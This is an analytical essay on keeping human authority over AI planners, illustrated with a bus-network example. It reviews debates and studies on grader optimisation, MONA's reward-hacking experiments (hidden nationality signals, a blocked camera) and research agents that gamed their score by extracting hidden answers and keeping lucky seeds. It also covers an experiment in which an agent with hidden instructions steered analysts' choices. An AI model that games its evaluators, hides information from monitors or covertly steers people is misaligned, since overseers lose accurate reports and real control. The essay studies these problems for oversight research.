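Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that dividing the work makes advanced AI safe. In a 2022 essay on plans for AI alignment, he replied to an imaginary "Eric", who he said might not fairly represent the real Eric Drexler. Soares expected that if AI were split into services, either none would have the general intelligence needed for the hardest tasks, which would make the arrangement irrelevant, or one would, and people would still face the full problem of making a highly capable system pursue what they want. He also expected undivided systems to become dangerous before people and their narrow services could prevent it.

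In the bus project, the route planner would be that service. If it had its own motive and understood the council, the critics and its position in the process, it could design networks that served that motive and passed every check. It would still have the motive if its access to the timetables were taken away.

Drexler replied that Soares had misunderstood the claim. His model divides roles without limiting the intelligence of the systems that fill them. It is supposed to be safe because collusion is difficult. If a planner hides something, the critics, the monitors and the agents that carry out the plan could each expose it. In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler adds that defectors make large conspiracies difficult even among humans, and that deliberate diversity among AI systems can "almost guarantee" that attempts to coordinate fail.

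The benefit of using several critics depends on how independent their mistakes are. Suppose each of three critics misses one flaw in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same flaw one time in a thousand. But suppose each still misses one in ten, and their shared training makes them all miss the same 5% of flaws. Even if their remaining mistakes are independent, all three now miss about one flaw in twenty, fifty times as many. Adding more critics with the same training would hardly lower that rate.

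Drexler's reply is therefore weakest for the cheapest open agency, in which one model plays every role. The planner and its critics would share blind spots, and they might also share any motive the model had acquired in training. Diversity is a reasonable requirement, but "almost guarantee" is a strong claim to make without experiments on systems as capable as those Soares has in mind.

Dalrymple's design accepts that the planning component may be extremely capable and relies on the specification and the verifier to constrain it. A deceptive plan would have to satisfy a proof, which is harder than persuading a critic. However, one commenter noted that anything able to find such a plan would also put the theorem under adversarial pressure. A capable planner would search for places where the model differs from reality, and a plan that exploited one of them could be harmful and still pass verification.

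A defender of these designs can admit that they avoid Soares's problem without solving it. A city only needs a planner whose next plan it can check, not one to which it could safely hand over its future. To check plans using an open agency, the city could buy its planner and critics from different companies, though it would still want to know how much the systems' training overlapped.

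## Plans made to win approval

Soares worried about a planner with a hidden motive of its own. A planner can also get past its evaluators without such a motive if its designers give it the task of pleasing them. Suppose the city's software has learned from past meetings that the transport committee studies the daytime map, skims the timetables and seldom opens the annexes. If its task is to produce the network that the committee will rate highest, its best plan may be to cut evening services, move the bus-hours to routes on the daytime map and list the cuts in an annex, even if it has no aim of harming the hillside estate.

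Grader optimisation means searching for whatever the evaluator will rate highly rather than what the evaluator wants. It matters for human-centred autonomy because the council in this example keeps every formal right, including the right to reject the plan, but still approves a network its members would dislike if they understood it.

### Diamonds and ratings of diamonds

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in two essays in 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, that nobody should design a planner to seek high ratings. His example is an AI that is supposed to make as many diamonds as possible. One component, the actor, proposes plans. Another, the grader, estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. The argument goes as follows:

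1. The designers succeed in making the actor pursue a single thing, the highest possible rating.
2. A rating is an estimate of diamonds, and an estimate can be wrong. The actor has no reason to prefer a plan that makes diamonds over one that earns the same rating without making any.
3. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and nobody knows how to build a grader that is right about all of them. Some plans therefore get enormous ratings that they don't deserve.
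4. A powerful search for the highest rating will find such plans.
5. The better the actor becomes at its task, the less its plans have to do with diamonds.

A smarter grader doesn't obviously help. If the grader is a program that counts the diamonds in existence 100 years from now, the actor can arrange for a great many to exist briefly on that date. Turner also imagined a grader of enhanced humans who think about each plan for 5,000 years before writing down a number. He argued that some possible plan would impair their judgment and make them write down a huge number.

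He compared two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. They behave alike when they are young. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates any plan that involves him slightly higher. The second child learns this and starts spending time near the gym. As he gets cleverer, he finds larger errors in her judgment, and his ratings depend less and less on his schoolwork.

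Turner's argument applies only to planners that want high ratings and design plans to exploit a grader's honest ratings. It does not cover a planner that breaks into the grader and changes the number. Nor does it cover someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, because he wants the fun and uses his own rating only to find it. The argument also leaves open whether developers may rate an AI's behaviour during training, since a system trained with people's ratings need not end up wanting ratings.

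The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Turner was about 95% confident that developers would not train a grader that is secure against an actor of the same intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. These are personal estimates, and the danger depends a good deal on what the actor can propose. A planner that can only choose among forty existing timetables has little room to fool anybody. Turner accepted that a small set of options makes the problem mild, but he thought a smart approval-directed agent would find ways to exploit its overseer once its possible actions included a few paragraphs of English, and the bus planner's report to the committee is much longer than that.

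Human-centred autonomy doesn't require a planner that seeks approval. The council can judge plans from software that is trying to shorten journeys, so that its approval is a check on the search, not the goal. It is less clear whether designers can keep approval from becoming the goal, since it is also the most convenient signal to train on.

### Choosing the best-rated plan

A planner that has no information about the committee still faces a milder form of the same problem, which decision theorists call the optimiser's curse. The highest-rated of many options is likely to be one that the rater overrated.

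Let V be the true value of a bus network, in minutes saved on the average journey compared with a typical draft. The rater sees V plus an error E:

rating = V + E

Suppose V and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner generates 100 networks at random and submits the one with the best rating.

The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. Ratings are more spread out, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, because they combine two sources of variation. The best rating therefore averages about 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.5 minutes. V and E contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of a high rating is real and half is error, and the winning network's real value is about 1.8 minutes.

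| Networks searched | Expected rating of the winner | Expected true value of the winner | True value with a perfect rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Asking for 10,000 drafts instead of 100 still saves the city almost another minute per journey. But the gap between the rated and actual benefit grows by about half, so a council that believed the ratings would be more disappointed, even though its network would be better.

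If the council knows how large the errors usually are, it can correct for them by halving every rating. It can also pay for a better rater. If the standard deviation of the error is halved, the expected true value of the draft chosen from 100 rises to about 2.2 minutes. That is nearly as much as the 2.3 minutes expected with the original rater and 1,000 drafts.

All of this assumes that large errors are extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. Suppose instead that one draft in a thousand has a feature that the rater misreads, such as a route that the forecasting model counts twice, and that this adds 10 to the draft's rating whatever its true value. A batch of 100 drafts will usually contain no such draft, and the winner's expected true value falls only slightly, to 1.6. A batch of 10,000 will contain about ten, and one of them will almost certainly win. The winner's expected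 rating is then about 12, but its expected true value is 1.1, so the city can expect a worse network from the larger batch.

Errors with heavy tails have a similar effect. In a heavy-tailed distribution, huge values are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. If the errors have heavy tails and the true values do not, then as the search grows, the winner's rating keeps rising but its expected true value falls back towards 0, the expected value of a draft picked at random.

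One possible remedy is to search less. In quantilisation, a planner chooses at random from, say, the top tenth of ordinary plans instead of taking the best one. Turner objected that someone would have to decide which plans count as ordinary and where to make the cut, and he doubted that a safe setting exists for ambitious tasks. The method looks more promising for a bus network, because the city can start from networks that other cities have run.

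The calculation describes a planner that finds the committee's errors by accident. A planner with a good model of the committee can work out which mistakes it makes and design a network to exploit them, without drawing up 10,000 networks first. The numbers above therefore understate the problem Turner described, and halving every rating would not solve it.

### Planners with values of their own

Turner's alternative is an AI that cares about diamonds, like the child who cares about working hard. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in the comments that this moves the difficulty without removing it, because any capable planner selects its plans very strongly for something. People's ideas about what is good have to shape that selection at some point, and if they shape it slightly wrongly, the planner will skilfully pursue the wrong thing.

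For a planner that seeks ratings, this happens when a plan fools the rater, but for a planner with values it happens earlier, when people give it those values. Shah asked how the mother could be sure her child would learn to value hard work rather than difficult challenges, which would lead him to enrol in ever harder courses while his grades got worse. Similarly, trainers might mistake a picture of a diamond in front of an AI's camera for a real diamond and reward the plan that put it there, which would encourage the AI to make pictures.

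Turner answered that values don't have to be exact, and that most people love their mothers without a perfect definition of love. He added that a planner seeking high ratings benefits from mistakes in the evaluation and so looks for them, while a planner seeking diamonds tries to avoid mistakes because it would end up with fewer diamonds if it misjudged a plan.

Shah was not persuaded, because the planner can avoid only what it recognises as a mistake. He described a diamond-making AI that finds a way to save energy by letting in some impurities. The AI has to examine its own concept of a diamond to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as one, and a strong preference for efficiency may push it towards a lenient answer. If its trainers had taught it to value pictures, it would make them without recognising a mistake. The researcher Steven Byrnes, who also took part in the discussion,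 made the related point that the conflict between the programmer and the AI has only moved out of view.

Turner's distinction still seems useful, since a planner that searches for its evaluator's weaknesses is worse to work with than one that finds them by accident. But the distinction doesn't make human judgment less important, because people would have to recognise good and bad plans to give a planner the right values, and keep checking whether they had succeeded.

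Shah also argued that evaluators can be improved. They only need to be reliable enough that the planner they are judging can't exploit their errors, not right about every conceivable plan. He thought much of Turner's pessimism came from imagining an evaluator who sees only the finished plan. If the plan is to synthesise a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, for example, nobody can judge it without knowing what the sequence is for. A better evaluator would also see the reasoning that produced the plan, and perhaps the AI's whole training history. It would reject any plan that made the planner much more intelligent without improving the evaluator to match.

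Byrnes listed circumstances in which he expected grader optimisation to fail badly. One is when people specify the grader once and for all instead of letting it develop gradually as the range of possible plans widens. Another is when the grader scores plans only on their consequences, and not on other features such as whether they resemble a known kind of trick. The risk is also higher when the planner searches through very unusual plans than when it chooses from a short approved list. A city has some control over all of these, because it can revise its criteria every year, prohibit certain methods outright, and require the software to start from the existing network.

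He also thought the debate conflated two kinds of planner. Any planner that compares options has some part that scores them, and this is harmless. The problem arises when the planner's model of the world includes the scorer and the planner aims to make that scorer give a high score. Byrnes compared this second kind to a hedonist, who acts to feel good about his own thoughts, while other people do what they feel motivated to do. Turner replied that he had no objection to the harmless kind.

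### Rewarding foresight instead of results

The debate over diamonds was theoretical, but by then developers were already using human ratings to train language models to produce answers that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, reported an experiment in which nobody asked the models to mislead anyone, but RLHF made them better at convincing people that their answers were correct without making the answers correct more often.

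Two papers proposed opposite remedies in January 2025. Liang and colleagues suggested showing raters a simulation of what an AI's advice would lead to, so that they could rate it with hindsight. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Shah as senior author, recommended that raters use foresight instead.

The paper deals with reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. Some hacks take a single step, such as flattering the user, while others take several steps, none of which would be enough alone. Suppose the bus planner designs a passenger survey that the city later uses to score the planner's network. The planner could send the survey only to daytime riders and then draw a network that suits them. The survey would look reasonable to the committee, and the network would score well.

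Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this, because it reinforces an early step for the rewards that arrive later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", cuts that connection. The two methods train the AI to choose each step so as to maximise different sums:

ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA: reward for this step + an overseer's forecast of how much this step will help later

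Under MONA, the planner gets credit for the survey only if the committee, on reading it, expects it to be useful. The planner gets no extra credit if the survey would secretly help it next month, so the committee doesn't need to be able to detect the hack. The planner can still learn to work towards distant goals, but only through steps whose value the committee can see in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three artificial settings. Two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each, and the third was a simple grid.

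| Setting | What the AI had to do | Hack under ordinary training | Behaviour under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass | Wrote more useful tests and better code |
| Loan applications | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it | Hid the nationality in the tone of the summary | Decided without using nationality |
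| Boxes and a camera | Push one box into a hole, watched by a camera that ends the game | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

In the programming test, an AI judge checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training produced the higher measured reward, but the code from MONA did better on a separate set of good tests that the model never saw.

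The loan setting is closer to the committee's situation because the evaluator reads an explanation. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary training, the model avoided almost all of the monitor's penalties, yet scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It wrote a favourable summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the model wrote a doubtful summary that emphasised how little money was left over.

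This complicates Shah's suggestion that evaluators should see more of the planner's reasoning. If later rewards depend on that reasoning, it can carry signals that the evaluator doesn't notice. The monitor seems to have had little effect, though. In one run the researchers accidentally made it reward mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still hid the information. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

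Foresight was essential to the method. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on an outcome instead. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and checked whether its decision was right. The hack returned, because the model learned to sway the copy with the tone of its summaries. A prediction market might have the same weakness. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it was good.

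In human-centred autonomy, people judge results as well as plans, and this finding complicates that. The council should still check who is riding the buses a year later. But if it trains the next version of the planner on those results, it gives the planner an incentive to influence how they look. The council can instead use the results to improve its own forecasts, which is allowed under MONA.

An AI trained with MONA learns only steps its overseer finds promising, so it will not learn excellent steps that the overseer finds baffling. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have had great difficulty finding it. In the grid, letting the AI look further ahead tended to improve its performance but also made it more likely to block the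 camera. The paper presents MONA as preparation for AI that is much more capable than its overseers, and does not recommend it for the systems of its day, whose hacks people could still find and correct.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. The AI can still earn reward by making the current step look better than it is, so a single persuasive proposal can fool the committee. An entire bus network submitted at once is a single step, so to benefit from MONA, the city would have to divide the project into pieces small enough for the committee to judge accurately, such as the survey, the demand forecast and the routes for one district. The paper also acknowledges that removing a reward for hacking doesn't guarantee that the AI won't do it, because a model may have picked up the tendency elsewhere.

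The experiments were small and designed to make hacking possible. The researchers told the programming model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. The experiments show that a known mechanism can produce these hacks in language models and that removing it can prevent them, but not how often the hacks happen in commercial products.

### Research agents with a score to raise

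In April 2026, Anthropic ran a larger test of planning under a fixed standard by letting AI agents run a research project. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (led by the same Jiaxin Wen), describes nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. People chose the problem and the measure of success. Each agent proposed its own ideas, designed and ran experiments, analysed the results and shared its findings with the others.

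The problem was how to train a strong AI model when only a weaker one is available to teach it, which stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The measure was the share of the performance gap that a method closes:

share closed = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

If the weak teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the strong model would get 80% with perfect teaching, a student that reaches 70% has closed half the gap and scores 0.5.

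Two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and closed 23% of the gap on a set of judgments about chat responses. The agents closed 97% in five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison isn't quite even, because the agents worked more hours and could invent new methods, but the difference is very large. Some of the successful ideas came from directions the researchers had expected to fail.

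The 0.97 result carried over only partly to other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the best method closed 0.94 of the gap on mathematics problems and 0.47 on programming, about twice the human result. The second method tested closed 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only one idea at that scale and scored it in a simple way, so the failure may not be general. But they also concluded that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

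Some agents also tried to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it, bypassing the teacher.
- On programming, where the task was to predict whether code was correct, agents ran the code and read off the answer.
- Agents also worked out which AI model had written each piece of code, and which models' code was more often correct.
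- Some trained many copies of a method that differed only in their random starting points, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.
- Others extracted the hidden answers from the scoring system. An agent changed its prediction on one question, left the rest alone and watched whether the score rose or fell.

Keeping the luckiest copy deliberately exploits the optimiser's curse. If the copies differ only by chance, the best of a hundred scores is mostly error, yet it counts as progress. Wen and colleagues had allowed unlimited submissions, which made these tricks easier. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

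None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they blocked one, the agents found others. This supports Turner's claim that a strong search finds errors its designers missed. It gives less support to his claim that such a planner produces nothing of value, because the agents, whose task was to raise a number, found useful methods as well as tricks. People also caught the reported hacks, and Anthropic disqualified those entries. The researchers wrote that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than inventing them would have.

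Because cheating raised the score, people could detect it only by reading the methods and seeing that the weak teacher played no part in them. Anthropic recommends that people inspect both results and methods, and use evaluations the agents can't tamper with. It also suggests that the main obstacle in this kind of research may shift from having ideas to evaluating them.

A transport committee could take the same precautions. It could read how the planner arrived at the network, and keep a few measures secret, such as the time of the last bus in each district, applying them only to the finished proposal. The measures would not stay secret, though, because each rejection for failing one would give the planner a clue about what it was, much as the scoring system revealed its answers one question at a time.

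## Formal approval and real influence

Suppose the transport committee approves forty plans in a row without changing any. Someone reading the minutes could not tell whether the software has become very good at working out what the committee wants or the committee has stopped deciding.

Economists who study organisations distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (actual influence over what gets decided). A committee that rubber-stamps proposals, approving them without forming its own judgment, keeps its formal authority, but real authority passes to whoever writes the proposals.

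### Why companies separate proposing from approving

In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen asked why large companies survive even though the people who run them mostly risk other people's money. They divided a decision into four steps: proposing a use of resources (initiation), choosing which proposals go ahead (ratification), carrying them out (implementation), and measuring the results (monitoring). They called initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control".

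They hypothesised that when the managers of decisions don't bear most of the financial consequences, the organisations that survive give decision control to other people. In a large corporation, managers propose and implement decisions, a board ratifies and monitors them, and shareholders gain or lose the money. The owner of a corner shop can do all four jobs because she pays for her own mistakes. Large organisations can't just leave proposals to the owners, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among specialists and is hard to pass on. But if specialists approved their own proposals, nobody would protect the owners' interests.

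Human-centred autonomy divides the work in nearly the same place, and AI planners are an extreme case of what worried Fama and Jensen, because they bear none of the consequences of their plans. But in a corporation, competing managers tell the board about each other's failures, outside directors have reputations to protect, and everyone can see when the share price falls. A transport committee may lack such help, and if it is reviewing one piece of software, it has no rival managers to ask.

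### An approver who knows little

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, worked out how much influence an approver loses by being poorly informed. In their model, a principal has the right to choose one of several projects or to do nothing, which is worth 0. Some of the projects are so bad that nobody would choose blindly. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent learns it with probability e. Three things can then happen:

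1. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite project, which is worth B to her.
2. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. She accepts, because αB is better than nothing.
3. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

The agent therefore decides with probability (1 − E)e. With E = 0.1 and e = 0.9, that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The principal holds every formal right but decides with probability 0.1. In the remaining 9% of cases, nothing happens.

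She isn't being lazy when she accepts, since accepting is the best an uninformed principal can do if the agent's favourite is at least somewhat good for her. How much she loses by it depends on α:

principal's expected benefit = EB + (1 − E)eαB

If B is 10, this comes to 1 + 8.1α. With α at 1, she gets 9.1, close to the maximum, even though she hardly ever decides. With α at 0.5 she gets 5.05, and with α at 0.1 she gets 1.81. If the agent's preferred plan would harm her, she should refuse everything she hasn't understood and settle for 1. A transport committee can therefore justify approving plans it hasn't understood only if it has good reason to think that the planner's goals roughly match its own.

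AI companies may already be working with a low E. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, finds that people at these companies still set the broad direction of research and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. But people review very little of what the companies' AI agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. The share of transcripts that people read differs from E, because an executive deciding whether to release a model needs test results more than transcripts. However, AI agents now also summarise, filter and analyse those results.

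Aghion and Tirole showed that closer review, the obvious remedy, can backfire when the agent is human. He puts effort into finding good projects because he benefits when the principal accepts his proposal. The more often she is informed and overrules him, the less his effort is worth to him. Under a simple assumption about the cost of effort, e equals 1 − E, so raising E from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers e from 0.9 to 0.5. The table gives the principal's expected benefit, again with B at 10 and excluding the cost of reviewing.

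| | α = 0.9 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Light review (E = 0.1, e = 0.9) | 8.29 | 5.05 |
| Close review, and the agent slackens (E = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 7.25 | 6.25 |
| Close review, and the agent works as hard as before (E = 0.5, e = 0.9) | 9.05 | 7.25 |

When the principal's and agent's interests nearly coincide, the principal does worse by reviewing closely, even if reviewing takes her no time or effort. She may do better to keep herself too busy to interfere, or to give the agent the formal right to decide as well.

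### Where the comparison with employees fails

The last row of the table describes software. An AI bus planner searches just as carefully after the committee has rejected its last three networks, so Aghion and Tirole's reason for holding back from close review mostly disappears. Close review still takes time, and it may discourage people around the planner, such as transport staff, from offering ideas.

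Two other differences make the committee's job harder. First, the principal in the model knows α, and an employer can estimate it from years of working with someone and improve it with pay and promotion, but nobody can read an AI planner's α from its contract. Second, the planner may be serving somebody else. *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023) describes experiments in which language models acted as shopping assistants, with instructions to serve the customer but also with a company's values. GPT-4 overrode the customer's preferences in nearly every case. The older GPT-3.5 sided with the customer when it was told that the company would not see its decision, and split about evenly between the two when its explanation went to the company. Those models are long out of date, but a city that buys its planner from a bus manufacturer would still want to know what instructions came with it.

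In the model, E is also independent of the agent, but the committee learns about the network mostly from a document that the planner wrote. If the planner puts the evening cuts in an annex, it lowers E and therefore the committee's real authority, even though the committee's rights do not change.

### Take it or leave it

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a fully informed principal gets the project she prefers, because she can choose from all of them. A committee that may only approve or reject has less power, however much it knows. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal (1978) showed this in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, officials who want to spend as much as possible put a single budget to voters. If voters reject it, spending is set at a fixed fallback level.

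Suppose each bus network is a point on a line that shows how far its weekly bus-hours on the main roads are above or below the committee's ideal, in hundreds. The ideal is 0, and the present network is at −4, or 400 hours too few. The planner scores networks by average journey time and rates the one at 10 best. Assume that the committee always prefers the network closer to 0.

Any proposal between −4 and 4 is better for the committee than the present network. A planner looking for the fastest network that will pass would propose something just under 4, say 3.9, and the committee would accept. The city would go from 400 hours too few to 390 too many. Even if every councillor understood the proposal and voted sensibly, nearly all of the improvement would be by the planner's standard.

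The planner's power depends on how bad the alternative is. If the present network were at −1, the planner could get no further than 1, but if it were at −10, the planner could get almost everything it wanted. A city whose bus contract expires in a week is therefore badly placed to refuse a proposal. If the present network were already at 3, the planner could gain nothing, because the committee would reject anything higher.

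Romer and Rosenthal's result depends on voters being unable to ask for a different budget. Evaluative authority includes the right to revise, so a committee can send the plan back with "200 fewer hours on the main roads" and move it step by step towards 0. This is easier with an AI planner than with human officials, because the planner can produce another draft in hours. A department that has spent a year on a proposal will resist starting again, and a council may hesitate to ask. But the committee must first notice that the proposal is at 3.9, and it may not if the plan got there through a long series of small choices.

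### An experiment with hidden preferences

Anthropic's research on the use of its coding agent, Claude Code, found a clear division of labour in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how. If some of the agent's choices settle the outcome, people may decide what to build and still lose much of their influence. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic study, measured this in a randomised experiment on professional data analysts.

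Fifty analysts took part, using Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. They worked in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), they passed a knowledge test beforehand, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service, which about 40% had joined. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to everyone or end it. It had set a threshold of about a 3% to 4% rise in farm productivity but hadn't defined productivity.

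Each analyst made four analytical decisions, each between two defensible options, and then a recommendation. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, separately for each analyst and each decision, and the analysts didn't know this (Stephen Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for its assigned option. It could not invent data or conceal unfavourable results, and it could change its mind if the evidence clearly favoured the other option.

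| Decision | The two options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time between farms in and out of the service, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Farms covered | Farms that joined, or all members | 81% |
| Weighting | Every farm equal, or larger producers count for more | 90% |

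Across all four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, the figure would have been about 50%, because the coin was fair.

The registered measure of the effect was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). Analysts chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when the agent favoured the other. If nobody contradicted the agent just to be contrary, 72% of the choices depended on the coin. The other 28% would have been the same whichever way it fell, and half of those happened to match the agent's preference. The 72% figure is close to a direct measurement of the agent's real authority, and it isn't far from the 0.81 in the worked example, although the analysts could change every line of the analysis.

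In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its own. The analyst switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and 6% of those where it agreed. One analyst had spent more than forty minutes reading the background and writing a detailed plan. The agent recommended changes to two of the decisions, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Extending the service was recommended by 54% of analysts when the agent favoured extending it and by 36% when the agent favoured ending it. In the registered analysis, this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the earlier choices had already largely determined the recommendation, since each could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. In an exploratory analysis,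 the four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices without rereading the conversation, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100 on average) as those who had resisted at least once (73). An organisation will therefore learn little by asking its reviewers whether they decided for themselves.

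### How much the experiment proves

The analysts did not necessarily do anything wrong. Both options were defensible, so someone with no strong view lost little by accepting a well-argued suggestion, like the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model. The agent was also useful. Another eleven analysts chose to work without AI, and six of them made serious errors, compared with three of the fifty who used it. They also took longer, with a median time of 90 minutes compared with 65. This comparison is weaker than the randomised one because the eleven chose their own condition. It also does not show how much of the work a person should hand over. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a think-aloud study of 20 professionals, found that those who delegated more to an agent finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions.

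But one of the four decisions wasn't really the analysts' to make. Whether productivity meant yield per unit of land or per unit of money depended on what the board wanted, yet 92% of the analysts used the definition the agent had picked at random. A reviewer looking only for mistakes would have found none, because neither definition was wrong.

Writing about military targeting, Davidovic argued that a person's judgment counts only if it helps explain the outcome. Here the coin explains most of the outcome. But she was writing about agents that process too much for a person to follow, whereas these analysts had the data, the code and about an hour. They could have asked for the other side of the argument, but in 39% of decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of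 the study. IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect.

The design has limits. The study used one task with synthetic data, the analysts were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. No comparison group worked with an opinionated human colleague, who might have been just as persuasive. The agent had hidden instructions to take a side, which an ordinary assistant might do less consistently.

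An ordinary assistant still tends to favour some options over others. With no assigned side, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The experiment's coin flips spread the agent's influence evenly over both options. But in ordinary use, a hundred cities with the same planner could all receive the same interpretation of "quicker journeys", and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

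*The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), by Nonalgorithmic, describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants rated options for everyday financial or emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers were secretly set up to promote an option that the researchers had designed to be worse. In the financial scenarios, these advisers raised the share of people preferring a worse option by up to 38 percentage points, and between 79% and 87% of participants still called them helpful.

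By contrast, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) reports no difference in real donation decisions among people who had talked to an AI adviser, talked to a human adviser or received no advice. Participants still judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human. Perhaps people hold firmer views about giving away their own money than about statistical methods or fitness trackers. If so, the transport committee is more likely to lose real authority over matters its members have never considered than over those they already care about.

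### Restoring some influence

Herdağdelen and his co-authors suggest making decision points visible during the work and having agents give the best argument for each option and ask for the person's view before offering their own. The experiment didn't test these measures, since it varied only which side the agent took, but related research gives some idea of how well they might work. Another possible measure, based on the agenda-setter model, is to use more than one planner.

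A second planner ends the first one's monopoly on proposals. Suppose the second planner scores networks by how many residents can reach a stop, and its ideal is −6 on the line. If the first planner offers 3.9, the second can win with −3.8, the first can answer with 3.7, and the offers approach the committee's ideal of 0. This works because 0 lies between the two planners' ideals. If the second planner also scored journey times and its ideal were 8, both would prefer 3.9 to anything nearer 0, and neither would have a reason to move closer unless winning were one of its aims. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) develops a general version of this condition. Several AI systems with aims of their own can serve a person about as well as one that shares her aims, provided that some weighted mixture of their aims comes close to hers.

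Judging by the 91% figure, two copies of the same model with the same instructions would usually fail this condition. The Anthropic experiment is somewhat encouraging, though, because a few lines of instructions were enough to make the agent argue persuasively for an option it would not normally have chosen. A city could therefore give copies of one model different standards to plan by, which is cheaper than buying different models. Such instructions help with differences in emphasis, but they won't remove a hidden motive or a blind spot that all the copies share.

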